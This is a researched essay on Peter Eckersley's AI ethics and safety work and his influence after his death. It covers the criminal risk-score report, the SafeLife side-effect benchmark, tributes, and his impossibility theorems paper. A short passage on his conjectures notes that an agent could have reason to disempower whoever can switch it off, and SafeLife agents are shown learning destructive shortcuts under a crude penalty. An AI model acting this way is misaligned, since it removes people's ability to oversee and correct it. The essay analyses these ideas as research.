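# Peter Eckersley's influence on AI safety and AI ethics since his death in 2022

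## Eckersley's work on AI before 2022

Peter Eckersley (1978–2022) was an Australian computer scientist known for his work on internet privacy and security, who then spent about five years on artificial intelligence. From 2006 to 2018 he worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends privacy, free expression and security online, where he became Chief Computer Scientist. His best-known project there was Let's Encrypt, a service he co-founded in 2012 that issues free certificates, which websites need to encrypt their traffic. The journalist Julia Angwin wrote in The Markup that the service had issued a billion certificates by 2020.

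In 2018 he moved to the Partnership on AI (PAI), a body of companies, civil society groups and academics, as its first Director of Research. PAI announced that he would lead its research on ethics and fairness as well as on safety and robustness. He stayed until 2020. On his website's page *About Peter Eckersley*, he also listed a visiting senior fellowship at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and his last post, Chief Scientist of the AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a nonprofit he co-founded in 2021. He died on 2 September 2022.

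### AI ethics and AI safety

PAI gave him this broad brief as people worried about AI were dividing into two fields. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased risk scores, surveillance and decisions that nobody is accountable for. AI safety is research on keeping increasingly capable AI systems from causing severe unintended harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with giving those systems the right goals. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), both fields took formal shape from the mid-2010s, and AI ethics gained momentum as deployed systems began to do visible damage.

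People usually summed up the difference as "near-term" versus "long-term". In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) described open hostility between the camps. One side called talk of superhuman AI a distraction from real problems, while some on the other side thought their own problem was far more important than any other. Prunkl and Whittlestone also thought the shorthand conflated four questions: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. A biased scoring system in use today could entrench inequality for a very long time, so its technology is near-term but its effects are long-term.

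Funding pushed safety research further towards extreme risks. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, as explicitly prioritising risks from advanced AI because it cared most about developments that would affect many people deeply. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, traced much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Eckersley had sat on the board of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

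Ethics researchers had their own conferences, including the one now called FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), and safety researchers seldom published at them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that 97.1% of safety papers from 2020 to 2025 appeared at mainstream AI conferences and only 63 at the three ethics venues, whereas ethics papers appeared at both. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from the same years and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. However, they sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. The split seems to have been more about collaboration than subject matter.

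Eckersley published on both AI safety and AI ethics. While still at EFF, he and colleagues charted how fast AI systems were improving on standard tests. He was fifth of 26 authors, listed in order of contribution, on *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, which examined how criminals and states might use AI in attacks. He was last of ten on *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), by Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, an interview study which found that organisations used explanations of AI decisions mostly to help their own engineers and seldom to inform the people affected. He also wrote a 2018 paper on impossibility theorems and AI goals, and worked on whether language models are calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

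### The report on risk scores

The clearest example of his work on present harms is the Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published in April 2019. A risk assessment tool is a statistical formula that combines facts about a defendant, such as age, criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, into a score. It weights each fact by how it correlated with an outcome in past cases, such as a missed court date or a new arrest. Many tools then sort the scores into bands, from 1 to 10 or from low to high, and a judge may consult the band when deciding whether to jail someone before trial.

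PAI took up the subject because California had passed Senate Bill 10, a law that would abolish cash bail and make courts use such scores. Angwin and a team at the news organisation ProPublica had already given reason to doubt such scores by obtaining thousands of them from a court in Florida and showing that they overpredicted future arrests of Black defendants.

The report lists no individual authors. PAI's staff wrote it with partner organisations, some 30 to 40 of which supplied text or suggestions. Angwin later called it "his report", but Eckersley described it more modestly in a note on his website with the same title as the report, writing that "we convened" a group of experts from technology companies and civil society. He also spoke for the report in public, telling the broadcaster KQED that the tools were "extremely approximate, extremely inaccurate". It is safest to treat the report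 as a collective document from the research programme he directed.

PAI set out ten minimum requirements and believed that no existing tool would meet them all. The first is that the data must measure what the tool is meant to predict. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but their records show arrests. Arrests nearly match actual offenses for bank robbery, since banks report almost every case, but not for marijuana possession, because police arrest Black Americans far more often than white Americans although both use the drug at similar rates. A formula fitted to arrests therefore partly predicts what the police will do. PAI suggested correcting the data against independent surveys of crime victims, and knew of no tool whose makers had done so.

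Under the second requirement, developers must measure and reduce bias. Leaving race out of the formula does not achieve this, because other answers stand in for race, such as whether a defendant's friends have ever been arrested. A harder problem is that two reasonable tests of fairness conflict. One is calibration within groups, which requires a score of 60% to mean a 60% chance of rearrest in every group. The other is an equal false positive rate, which requires that, among people who would *not* be rearrested, the same share of each group receive a high score.

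A hypothetical example shows how a tool can pass the first test, calibration, but fail the second, equal false positive rates. Suppose a tool gives everyone either a 60% or a 20% chance of rearrest, and both scores are accurate for two groups of 100 people. Fifty people in group A and 25 in group B get the high score. Of the 60 people in A who are not rearrested, 20 had the high score, a false positive rate of 33%. In B, 10 of the 70 did, a rate of 14%. The gap comes from the difference in recorded rearrest rates, 40% in A and 30% in B, and no change to the formula can remove it without making the scores less accurate. PAI left the choice between the tests to law and policy, but advised against tools that do very badly on either.

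Several of the other requirements concern how judges can use the results. A tool must not merge different risks into one score, as many did with missed court dates and new arrests. Someone who misses a hearing for lack of childcare or a bus needs a reminder or a lift rather than jail. The score should also come with a margin of error, because a 60% risk that could be anywhere from 30% to 90% is a weak reason to jail someone. Labels can also mislead judges. On one five-point scale, only 35% of the people in the highest band missed court or were rearrested, but a judge might well have read "five out of five" as near certainty. PAI also wanted the data and formulas open to outside researchers, with no exemption for trade secrets, and wanted defendants to be able to challenge their scores.

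Even if a tool met all ten requirements, its scores would rest on how other people with similar records behaved, and it is doubtful in principle whether a state may jail someone on that basis. PAI also questioned supporters' tendency to compare the tools with the existing system of judges and cash bail. Most of the experts it consulted thought the tools should instead be compared with other possible reforms, which might reduce detention more cheaply and without the same threat to civil rights. The experts agreed almost unanimously that current tools were unfit to support detention without an individual hearing, but they disagreed about whether improved tools ever could be fit for that use. The Partnership on AI's 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice*, therefore gave policymakers the choice to keep the tools out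 of decisions to incarcerate or to find a way to satisfy the requirements.

That allowed both sides to approve. Four days later Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that had long backed pretrial scoring, issued its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), which endorsed the principles but also defended "validated" tools. Some PAI members had feared something like this, that officials would set standards low enough for the tools to meet. Opinion later moved against the tools. EPIC, a privacy research group, recorded that the Pretrial Justice Institute, a leading promoter of them for a decade, had withdrawn its support. But 115 civil rights and technology groups had signed a statement against detention by algorithm before PAI published anything, and EPIC does not credit PAI with the change in its account. It is unclear whether courts or legislatures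 have drawn on the ten requirements since 2022.

### SafeLife

Eckersley's main technical contribution to AI safety dealt with a related fault, a target that omits part of what people care about. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), who both worked at PAI, presented a simulated world without people for testing the side effects of reinforcement learning. In this method, a program called an agent learns through trial and error to collect points. Wainwright (2020), in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, gave the example of a household robot sent to fetch coffee. Its owner wants the coffee quickly and does not think to add that the robot should avoid stepping on the cat.

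SafeLife is a grid of cells that follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes alive, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. A small disturbance can therefore spread far. The agent walks through the grid adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each living cell it places in a blue goal square, one point for each red cell it removes, and one point for reaching the exit. Green patterns don't affect the score, and SafeLife tests whether the agent leaves them intact without being instructed to.

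To measure the damage, Wainwright and Eckersley compared how the board would develop with and without the agent's actions. They ran a copy of the starting board without the agent for the length of the episode, then ran it for 1,000 more steps while recording how often each square held a green cell. They also ran the board the agent left behind for 1,000 steps and recorded the same frequencies. The side effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two resulting maps, which is the least work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell *n* squares adds tanh(*n*/5) to the score, or about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and a cell that disappears adds 1. Comparing the final board with the starting board would have been simpler, but it would have counted changes that the agent did not cause.

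In one kind of level, two patterns lie between the agent and the exit. The green pattern pulses steadily but falls apart if anything touches it, while the yellow one changes at random and soon grows back if damaged. A careful agent would cross the yellow pattern, but agents that pursue only points go through the green one because it is easier to cross. In tests on such levels, these agents reached the exit 64% of the time, and damage to the green pattern averaged 0.62, where 1 is the maximum.

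The main result was that agents did not become safe just by getting better at their tasks. Agents trained with a standard algorithm became competent within two million steps. Their side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as they stopped blundering about, then levelled off while their performance kept improving. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a crude remedy, deducting a penalty λ for every cell that differed from the starting board. The table gives average results for two tasks, again with 1 as the maximum.

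| Task | Penalty λ | Task completed | Damage to green | Damage to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, still board | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns, board with random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

On a static board, the penalty made the agents somewhat safer but reduced their performance. Where cells grew at random, it made the agents more destructive. Every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting board, so the agents learned to suppress the growth, and yellow damage rose from 0.09, about the level of measurement noise, to 0.91. This is evidence against one simple penalty, which the authors offered as a baseline for better methods to beat.

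A few researchers used SafeLife in their own work. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used it to test a subtler penalty, which discourages an agent from changing how well it could pursue a second goal. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used the damage signal to train a separate "safety agent" meant to carry over to new tasks. In October 2020 PAI opened a public leaderboard with Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for machine learning. The company's *Measuring Safety in Reinforcement Learning* described a fixed set of 100 puzzles and named Eckersley as a collaborator.

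The latest traceable work with SafeLife results is *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (June 2022), whose description of SafeLife repeats the 2020 side effects paper almost word for word. The Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* page lists nothing newer than the leaderboard, although PAI still counts the environment among the results of its *Safety Critical AI* programme. Other researchers may have used SafeLife since Eckersley died, but all the documented uses predate his death.

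## What colleagues and institutions said after his death

Eckersley learned that he had cancer only a week before he died, and most of the tributes appeared within days of his death. The people who wrote them had known him at different points in his career and remembered different work. Most wrote about encryption and mentioned AI in a sentence or two.

### Colleagues from digital rights

Cindy Cohn, then EFF's executive director, wrote its tribute to Eckersley. She credited him with starting the work that made encrypted web traffic normal, and noted that by 2021 about 90% of visits to web pages used encryption. She was also more open about his faults than most mourners, writing that his single-mindedness "could sometimes lead him to step on toes and gloss over problems".

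Cohn's two sentences on AI, near the end of her piece, are unreliable. She wrote that Eckersley left EFF to study the malicious use of AI and that he founded AOI, which she called "a collaboration between major technology companies, civil society, and academia". That phrase describes PAI, which she did not mention. Eckersley's speaker biography at Stanford Law School, from his time at PAI, describes PAI in almost the same words, including the closing phrase about ensuring that AI benefits humanity. Someone at EFF probably confused his two later jobs.

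Other accounts repeated the mistake. EFF's memorial profile, *Peter Eckersley*, says he left in 2018 and founded AOI to draw attention to malicious AI, omitting his two years at PAI. The security news site Dark Reading relied on EFF's announcement for *Internet Security & Encryption Pioneer Peter Eckersley Passes at 43*, and reported that he had founded a firm to monitor malicious uses of AI. The phrase may come from the title of the 2018 report on malicious use that he co-wrote while still at EFF. In *Peter Eckersley's homepage*, he had described AOI as a nonprofit working on "artificial intelligence and transformations of capitalism". Anyone who learned about his AI work from EFF would have thought he campaigned against AI misuse, and would have learned nothing about his work on fairness or alignment.

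Other friends from the same field did not mention AI. Sid Stamm, who had worked with him on privacy at the browser maker Mozilla, remembered in *pde* (2022) how Eckersley won over people who often disagreed with him and turned their energy towards making the web safer. On the Linux news site LWN, dkg (2022), in *Peter Eckersley RIP*, called him "clever and open and contrary" and thought the prospects for the internet, and for technology in general, were worse without him. *Peter Eckersley, co-creator of Let's Encrypt, dies at just 43* (2022), from the security company Sophos, focused on the certificate service.

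### The tributes that dealt with AI

Seth Schoen, EFF's first staff technologist, had worked with Eckersley on Let's Encrypt. On the night of Eckersley's death, he posted *Peter Eckersley, may his memory be a blessing* (2022) on the Let's Encrypt forum. In a short account of Eckersley's AI research, Schoen mentioned "a demonstration that human values probably cannot be systematized" in a way that gives a clear and consistent answer in every situation. He was referring to Eckersley's 2018 paper on impossibility theorems.

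Schoen was also more accurate than EFF about AOI. He wrote that Eckersley founded it to examine parallels between the bad outcomes that emerge in economies and in machine learning. A company pursuing profit and a program pursuing points can both cause harm nobody wanted, because the target leaves something out. Schoen described the last part of his friend's career as work on the "ethics and safety" of AI, without treating them as rival causes. Schoen kept correcting the post for two weeks and passed on the family's request for donations to AOI.

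Julia Angwin met Eckersley at a privacy event in 2010 and built a scorecard of secure messaging services with him in 2014. In her column for The Markup, she wrote that he was almost always ahead of her, and that bias in criminal risk scores was the first problem she had diagnosed before he did. She credited him with the ten requirements and with asking whether courts should use risk scores at all. Their last conversation was a video call about his new AI institute, but she did not describe its work or mention alignment or SafeLife.

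*Peter Eckersley (1979-2022)* (technicalities, 2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum the day after he died, was the only tribute to cover both fields in any detail. It said that his work "bridged AI ethics and AI safety", and its examples included self-driving cars, predicting reoffending, impossibility theorems and the security of emulated minds (minds that run as software). It also mentioned that he was mentoring for PIBBSS, a programme that brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety.

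The writer seems to have pieced much of this together from public sources. The title gives Eckersley's year of birth as 1979, which a commenter had found on Facebook, but his family later told Schoen it was 1978. In the comments, the writer joked that they were both "digging around in a privacy advocate's data exhaust". The claim that Eckersley bridged the two fields therefore looks like an inference from his list of projects. It is reasonable, but weaker than testimony from a researcher he had brought from one field into the other.

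Two commenters recalled talking to him about AI safety. Orpheus_Lummis met him in 2018 at an event on the subject and hoped that AOI would continue. Esben Kran visited his home in San Francisco to discuss how incentives might keep decision-makers aligned with society. Both found him generous and original, though neither described a project that changed because of these conversations.

### The dedication of *The Alignment Problem*

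The forum obituary also contains the most specific claim of influence of any tribute. In it, technicalities writes that Brian Christian dedicated *The Alignment Problem* (2020) to Eckersley, who had "convinced his friend Brian Christian of it". The book is a popular history of attempts to make machine learning systems do what people want, covering biased algorithms and the long-term worries of safety researchers. If Eckersley persuaded Christian that the problem was real, he reached many readers who had never heard of him. But technicalities does not quote the dedication or explain when Eckersley persuaded Christian, or of what exactly.

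In a podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *#92 – Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (2021), Christian said he committed to the book full-time in the summer and autumn of 2016. He recalled that ProPublica's investigation of risk scores and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* both came out that summer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned abstract worries about AI into problems machine learning researchers could work on. Christian suspected that research on fairness and research on safety were "really part of the same project". The problem of getting a system to do what people want is the same for a six-variable formula that recommends parole and a language model with 100 billion connections.

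Christian interviewed about 100 people, and roughly half of those he tried the idea on disagreed. He told Wiblin that his own views were closest to those of Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems* and now heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei had told him early on that the two sets of problems were closely related, even at a technical level.

The dates make it harder to know what Eckersley contributed. According to the forum obituary, he moved into AI risk work around 2017, when Christian was already working on the book. Eckersley may have argued about AI with his friends well before he made it his job, or he may have convinced Christian of something narrower than the need for a book, and either would be consistent with a dedication.

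Christian had planned a tenth chapter for his book, on systems that must serve people who want different things, but he ran out of time and space. It would have drawn on social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. This is the part of the subject closest to Eckersley's 2018 paper, but Christian traced his interest in it to seeing the philosopher Nick Bostrom reading a textbook on social choice in 2016 or 2017. He also told Wiblin that he saw the world's largest problems as alignment problems, since societies pursue measures such as GDP that leave out much of what people value. That is close to Schoen's description of AOI, and it is unclear whether Christian or his friend Eckersley had the idea first.

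The dedication in Christian's book is good evidence of a personal debt and would be the clearest sign that Eckersley changed how somebody else thought about AI, but it is weak evidence that the book's central argument was his. Eckersley had also done this persuading by 2020, so after his death its influence continued through people reading the book.

### PAI, AOI and the Internet Hall of Fame

The organisations where he had worked on AI left little public record of their response to his death. The Partnership on AI (PAI) posted a tribute on Twitter, but none of the eight posts on its blog from 18 August to 30 November 2022 was a memorial article. Those posts included announcements of new leadership appointments on 8 September and new board members a week later. This was a limited response to the death of PAI's first Director of Research, although he had left two years earlier. No public statement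 on his death by the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) could be found either. Its staff had just lost a co-founder and may have preferred to mourn in private.

The Internet Hall of Fame, run by the nonprofit Internet Society, inducted Eckersley posthumously in 2023 for helping to spread HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. This was the main formal honour he received after his death. The Hall of Fame's profile, *Peter Eckersley*, mentions AI only in listing his post at the Partnership on AI and the founding of the AI Objectives Institute. Its dates are right, unlike EFF's, but the honour is not evidence that he influenced AI.

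### Did he bridge the two fields?

The claim that Eckersley "bridged" AI ethics and AI safety could mean only that he worked in both, as the risk assessment report and SafeLife show. His Stanford Law School biography lists among his interests how to "translate ethical and safety concerns into mathematical constraints", an ambition that belongs to both fields.

Eckersley's influence could also mean that other people or ideas crossed between AI safety and AI ethics because of him. The best evidence for this is a list of Twitter eulogies that Orpheus_Lummis added to the forum obituary, with 57 links to posts from 55 accounts. The list includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Irving and Victoria Krakovna, who worked on safety at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It also includes Jess Whittlestone, who had written with Prunkl about the dispute between near-term and long-term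 concerns. Those from digital rights and security include EFF, Let's Encrypt, EFF's Eva Galperin, and Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook.

However, the list is limited evidence that Eckersley connected AI safety and AI ethics. One forum user, who had met him through AI safety, compiled it in three days and called it non-exhaustive. The eulogies it links to show that people mourned him, but not that he affected their research. Most of the people listed come from AI safety or digital rights. Few are known mainly for AI ethics, and the clearest example is Bobi Rakova, who works on holding algorithmic systems to account. Angwin is missing, perhaps because her column came out after the last update. The list mainly reflects a career that began in digital rights and moved to AI safety.

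Most of the longer tributes also describe the part of his work closest to the writer. This is only weak evidence against the claim, since people writing about a dead friend naturally describe what they did together. It matters more that none of these writers recalled Eckersley persuading a safety researcher to work on discrimination, or an ethics researcher to work on alignment.

People who knew him from his encryption work recalled him bringing groups together. Schoen credited him with uniting groups from EFF, Mozilla and the University of Michigan into a single team, which created Let's Encrypt. The Internet Hall of Fame honoured him partly for "cross-pollination" between nonprofits, companies and universities. The nearest equivalent in his AI work is the jointly written risk assessment report, but its subject lay within AI ethics. He seems to have been involved in both AI safety and AI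 ethics and to have been good at getting people to cooperate, but whether he got people from the two fields to cooperate with each other is undocumented.

### How separate the fields are now

In the 2021 interview, Christian told Wiblin he thought the two sides were growing closer. He said that more people had come to share his view and that safety researchers at Berkeley were writing papers with people at PAI. Two later studies measured the gap between the two sides and found little sign that it had closed.

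Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were within either safety or ethics. They also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, leaving out authors with only one paper. Only 16.9% of these pairs were within five steps of each other. The figure was 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same authors, so the separation is real but moderate.

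They also found that a tiny group connects the two fields. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between safety and ethics, and removing the 100 best-connected people reduced this share to zero. But with randomly shuffled labels, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains, and the same removal also reduced their share to zero. This weakens the finding, because any research community with a few very prolific authors would look fragile in this way, whatever its members disagreed about.

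In this sense, a "bridge" is an author through whom many of the chains run. The study cannot show whether Eckersley was one, because it covers only conference papers from 2020 onwards and most of his AI work dates from 2018 and 2019.

For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's total. Ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and safety papers outnumbered them for the first time in 2025. Much of the growth in safety papers came after Eckersley's death, with 160 in 2023 and 580 in 2024.

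AI ethics and AI safety researchers now publish more often at the same conferences. Ethics researchers published 40% of their papers at specialist ethics conferences in 2020–22 and 32% in 2023–25, with the rest at the large AI conferences where safety researchers also publish. The two groups still do very different work there, as these shares of each field's papers show.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
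|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Examine the inner workings of a model | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Study human subjects | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The first row is the most useful for judging change because Silva and Oduro also split the safety figure by period, giving 10.6% for 2020–22 and 11.3% for 2023–25. Safety research grew enormously after Eckersley died, but attention in safety research to the harms that ethics researchers study did not noticeably increase. Nothing connects him to the growth, and it would be just as wrong to blame him for the lack of convergence.

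Some of the contrast follows from the definitions. Silva and Oduro instructed the models to class social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem. They also counted only work on highly capable systems as safety, whereas Roytburg and Miller included robustness and explainability. To avoid this problem, Silva and Oduro checked how authors described racial harm, regardless of the paper's field. Of 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, only three used the vocabulary of safety. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, six of them in passing. A researcher who worked on both racial bias in scores used in court and the side effects of reinforcement learning would still be unusual.

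## The impossibility paper and its later use

Eckersley's most theoretical work on AI belongs to both AI safety and AI ethics, because its argument applies to a court's risk score as well as a powerful future system. He posted *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, subtitled "or why your AGI should not have a utility function", on 31 December 2018. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most of what people can. A utility function gives every outcome a number, so that a system can pursue the highest-scoring outcome. On his website, Eckersley listed the work as a poster at NIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2017 and a paper at SafeAI, a safety workshop, in 2019.

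The question predated Eckersley's career in AI. In the acknowledgements, he thanked Aaron Swartz, a programmer and internet activist who died in 2013, for inspiring the work and making the first attempt at it. The philosopher Toby Ord helped him frame the problem, and the safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested how to prove one of the theorems. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who later joined Anthropic, helped with the research and presented the early poster. Eckersley clearly had good contacts in AI safety by then, but their help doesn't show that the paper influenced them.

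### How reasonable principles form a cycle

Eckersley was concerned with systems whose ordinary work affects how well people live, or who lives at all. His examples were autonomous weapons, risk scores in criminal justice, tools that allocate doctors' time, and open-ended AI that acts without its designers' input. Government offices already use formulas for similar decisions. Britain's National Health Service, for instance, values a treatment by the years of life it adds, weighted by the quality of those years. Eckersley had little interest in whether a self-driving car should swerve into one person or five, since a car that could foresee such a choice could usually have avoided it.

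Population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people, gives reasons to distrust such formulas. If the goal is to maximise total wellbeing, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than any population of very happy people. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising average wellbeing instead leads to the Sadistic Conclusion. Suppose 1,000 people have a wellbeing of 100. Adding another 1,000 people at 90 lowers the average to 95, but adding ten tortured people at −100 lowers it only to about 98, so adding the tortured people counts as the better outcome.

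In 2000 the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any total order, meaning a ranking that compares every pair of outcomes, leads to at least one of six conclusions that most people would reject. Besides the two above, they include ranking one population over another of the same size in which everyone is happier, and holding that no number of very happy new lives could make up for one person's life becoming slightly worse than no life at all.

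Eckersley also used a simpler theorem by Arrhenius, which has four conditions. In a rough version with invented numbers, the proof starts with a million people at a very high wellbeing level of 100.

1. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1, whose lives are just worth living. Everyone already there gains, so the result is no worse than the start.
2. Put everyone at level 2. If the added group was large enough, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
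3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is clearly better.
4. Compare the result with the original million. Some very happy population must be at least as good as any crowd with lives barely worth living, however large. Let the original million be that population.

The first three steps imply that the crowd at level 3 is better than the original million, but the fourth implies that it is not. A total order cannot satisfy all four conditions because it must be transitive, meaning that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

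Eckersley thought similar conflicts were likely in any system with several goals that can't be reduced to one another, such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. He had no general proof, but he could point to new theorems about fairness in risk scores. Those theorems concern the same kind of conflict that the Partnership on AI left to law and policy in its report four months later.

### The two uncertainty theorems

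Schoen's tribute mentioned only the impossibility result, but Eckersley's own contribution was to argue from it that if principles people trust form a cycle, then people are unsure which outcome is better, and a system's objective should include that uncertainty. He also proved how much uncertainty the objective must include under two different ways of representing it.

One way is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes uncompared. If three conditions require A over B, B over C, and C over A, at least two of those pairs must be left uncompared. Leaving only C and A uncompared would not work, because A over B and B over C together put A over C, which violates the third condition. A system could instead keep A over B and leave C uncompared with both. The same reasoning works for a cycle of any length, because if only one comparison is left open, the others determine it.

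Two gaps are also enough to break the cycle. Arrhenius had considered whether moral theory gives no guidance on such cycles, but Eckersley thought this accepted much more uncertainty than necessary. Deciding what a system should do when it reaches a gap is harder. The system could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or keep looking for a clearly better option, but Eckersley admitted that none of these was ideal.

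The other way is to spread probability over several total orders, so that a system might be 70% sure that A is better than B. For this approach, Eckersley proved that in a cycle of *n* steps, at least one condition must have at least a 1/*n* chance of being violated. This is because every total order violates at least one condition in the cycle, so the *n* chances of violation add up to at least 1 and cannot all be smaller than 1/*n*. With three outcomes, a system can reach this minimum by giving three orders a probability of one third each.

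| Order, best first | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/3 | met | met | violated |
| B, C, A | 1/3 | violated | met | met |
| C, A, B | 1/3 | met | violated | met |

Each condition fails in one of the three orders, so each has a 1/3 chance of violation. A system certain of the first order would always meet two conditions and always violate the third. The minimum shrinks as cycles get longer: it is 1/4 for the four-step argument about populations and would be 1/10 for a ten-step one. It is therefore possible to be nearly sure of every principle in a long cycle.

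Eckersley suggested that a system of this kind could take the option most likely to be best if that option beat the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. In the example, A, B and C each have a one in three chance of being best, so the system would ask. Alternatively, it could pick at random from the options likely enough to be best. It would still violate some principles, but not always the same one. He concluded that machine learning researchers should avoid totally ordered objectives in high-stakes applications, and called their use there an ethical "type error", a programmer's term for supplying the wrong kind of data.

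### The two conjectures

Many AI safety researchers worry about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would have the same reason to seek power, since other people might get in their way. The paper ends with Eckersley's bolder claim that this danger is closely tied to moral certainty. He compared the danger to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on certainty about what is right.

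He put the idea as two conjectures. The first, the totalitarian convergence conjecture, is that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended, always favouring more of something, will try to disable or disempower other agents in all or almost all cases. The second, the pluralistic non-convergence conjecture, is that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not do this to other agents unless those agents probably threaten a wide range of objectives.

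The paper does not prove either conjecture. Its theorems are about how to rank outcomes, not how an agent would treat people who might interfere with it, so they provide little support for either one. The second conjecture also has a large exception. Someone who can switch an agent off threatens almost any objective it might turn out to have, so even a very uncertain agent could have a reason to disempower that person. The conjectures are an interesting research proposal, but not a reason to consider uncertain agents safe.

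### Can an uncertain agent still have a utility function?

The main objection is that uncertainty does not get rid of the utility function. An agent that is unsure which utility function is right can weight each candidate by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected utility across them. Uncertainty about values is already central to a well-known approach to alignment. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell the view that advanced AI systems should make decisions while uncertain about human values. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes a stricter position, on which nobody who knew all the facts about the universe could still be unsure about utility, so the uncertainty is about the world and the utility function stays fixed.

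Eckersley had anticipated much of this. He considered weighing ethical theories by their probability, but argued that this would not escape the impossibility theorems. Averaging gives each outcome a single number, which produces another total order, and that order must also violate one of the conditions.

Suppose that each order of the three outcomes gives 2 points to its best outcome, 1 to the next and 0 to the worst, and that the agent gives the order A, B, C a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each. The expected scores are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C, so the agent will always choose A over C, even though it thinks C is 60% likely to be better. Averaging can be sensible when the stakes differ, but here it turns an uncertain objective back into a definite ranking.

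He made a similar point about systems that learn their goals from people. If such a system learns a total order, the problem remains at every stage of training, and its human supervisors will make choices that reflect the same conflicting principles.

The objection is right about the subtitle, since an agent can be uncertain and still have a utility function. Eckersley's best reply is that an agent should not always maximise the average. It could sample from the well-supported options or ask for supervision. His proposal therefore depends on the decision rule at least as much as on the uncertainty, and he left comparing such rules to future research.

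*Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* sets out the standard argument that an agent which departs from expected utility theory must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and, in at least one situation, certainly does better. Suppose an agent prefers A to a slightly worse version of A, but cannot compare either with B. It might swap A for B, then B for the worse version of A, and end up worse off than it started. It could avoid this by remembering that it once had A and refusing the second swap. Eckersley suggested "record keeping" for systems whose learned comparisons are too patchy to form a complete order, but did not work out the details.

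Another way out is to give up one of the principles, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in defending the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build such an answer into an AI system while people were so uncertain and there was no political consensus. His position is reasonable, but it is a judgement about who should settle moral disputes, which no theorem could establish. Without that judgement, the impossibility results show only that every total order violates at least one of the principles, and a designer might decide that the violation was acceptable.

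### Citations before and after his death

The fullest early uses of the paper came from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Eckersley's account of the impossibility theorems at length, including his explanation of how they produce a cycle. Eckersley had treated the theorems as a reason to design objectives differently, whereas Yampolskiy included them in a general argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI.

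Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, listed Eckersley's paper in a long table of theorems and discussed it in a paragraph with two substantive sentences. They classed it as a proven result about trade-offs, and did not mention either uncertainty theorem or the advice to use uncertain objectives. Later in the survey they came close to that advice without citing Eckersley. They noted that decisions with several criteria often yield no total order, only a set of options that nothing else beats, and suggested letting a person choose among them. They had revised the survey by early 2022, so it is not evidence of influence after his death.

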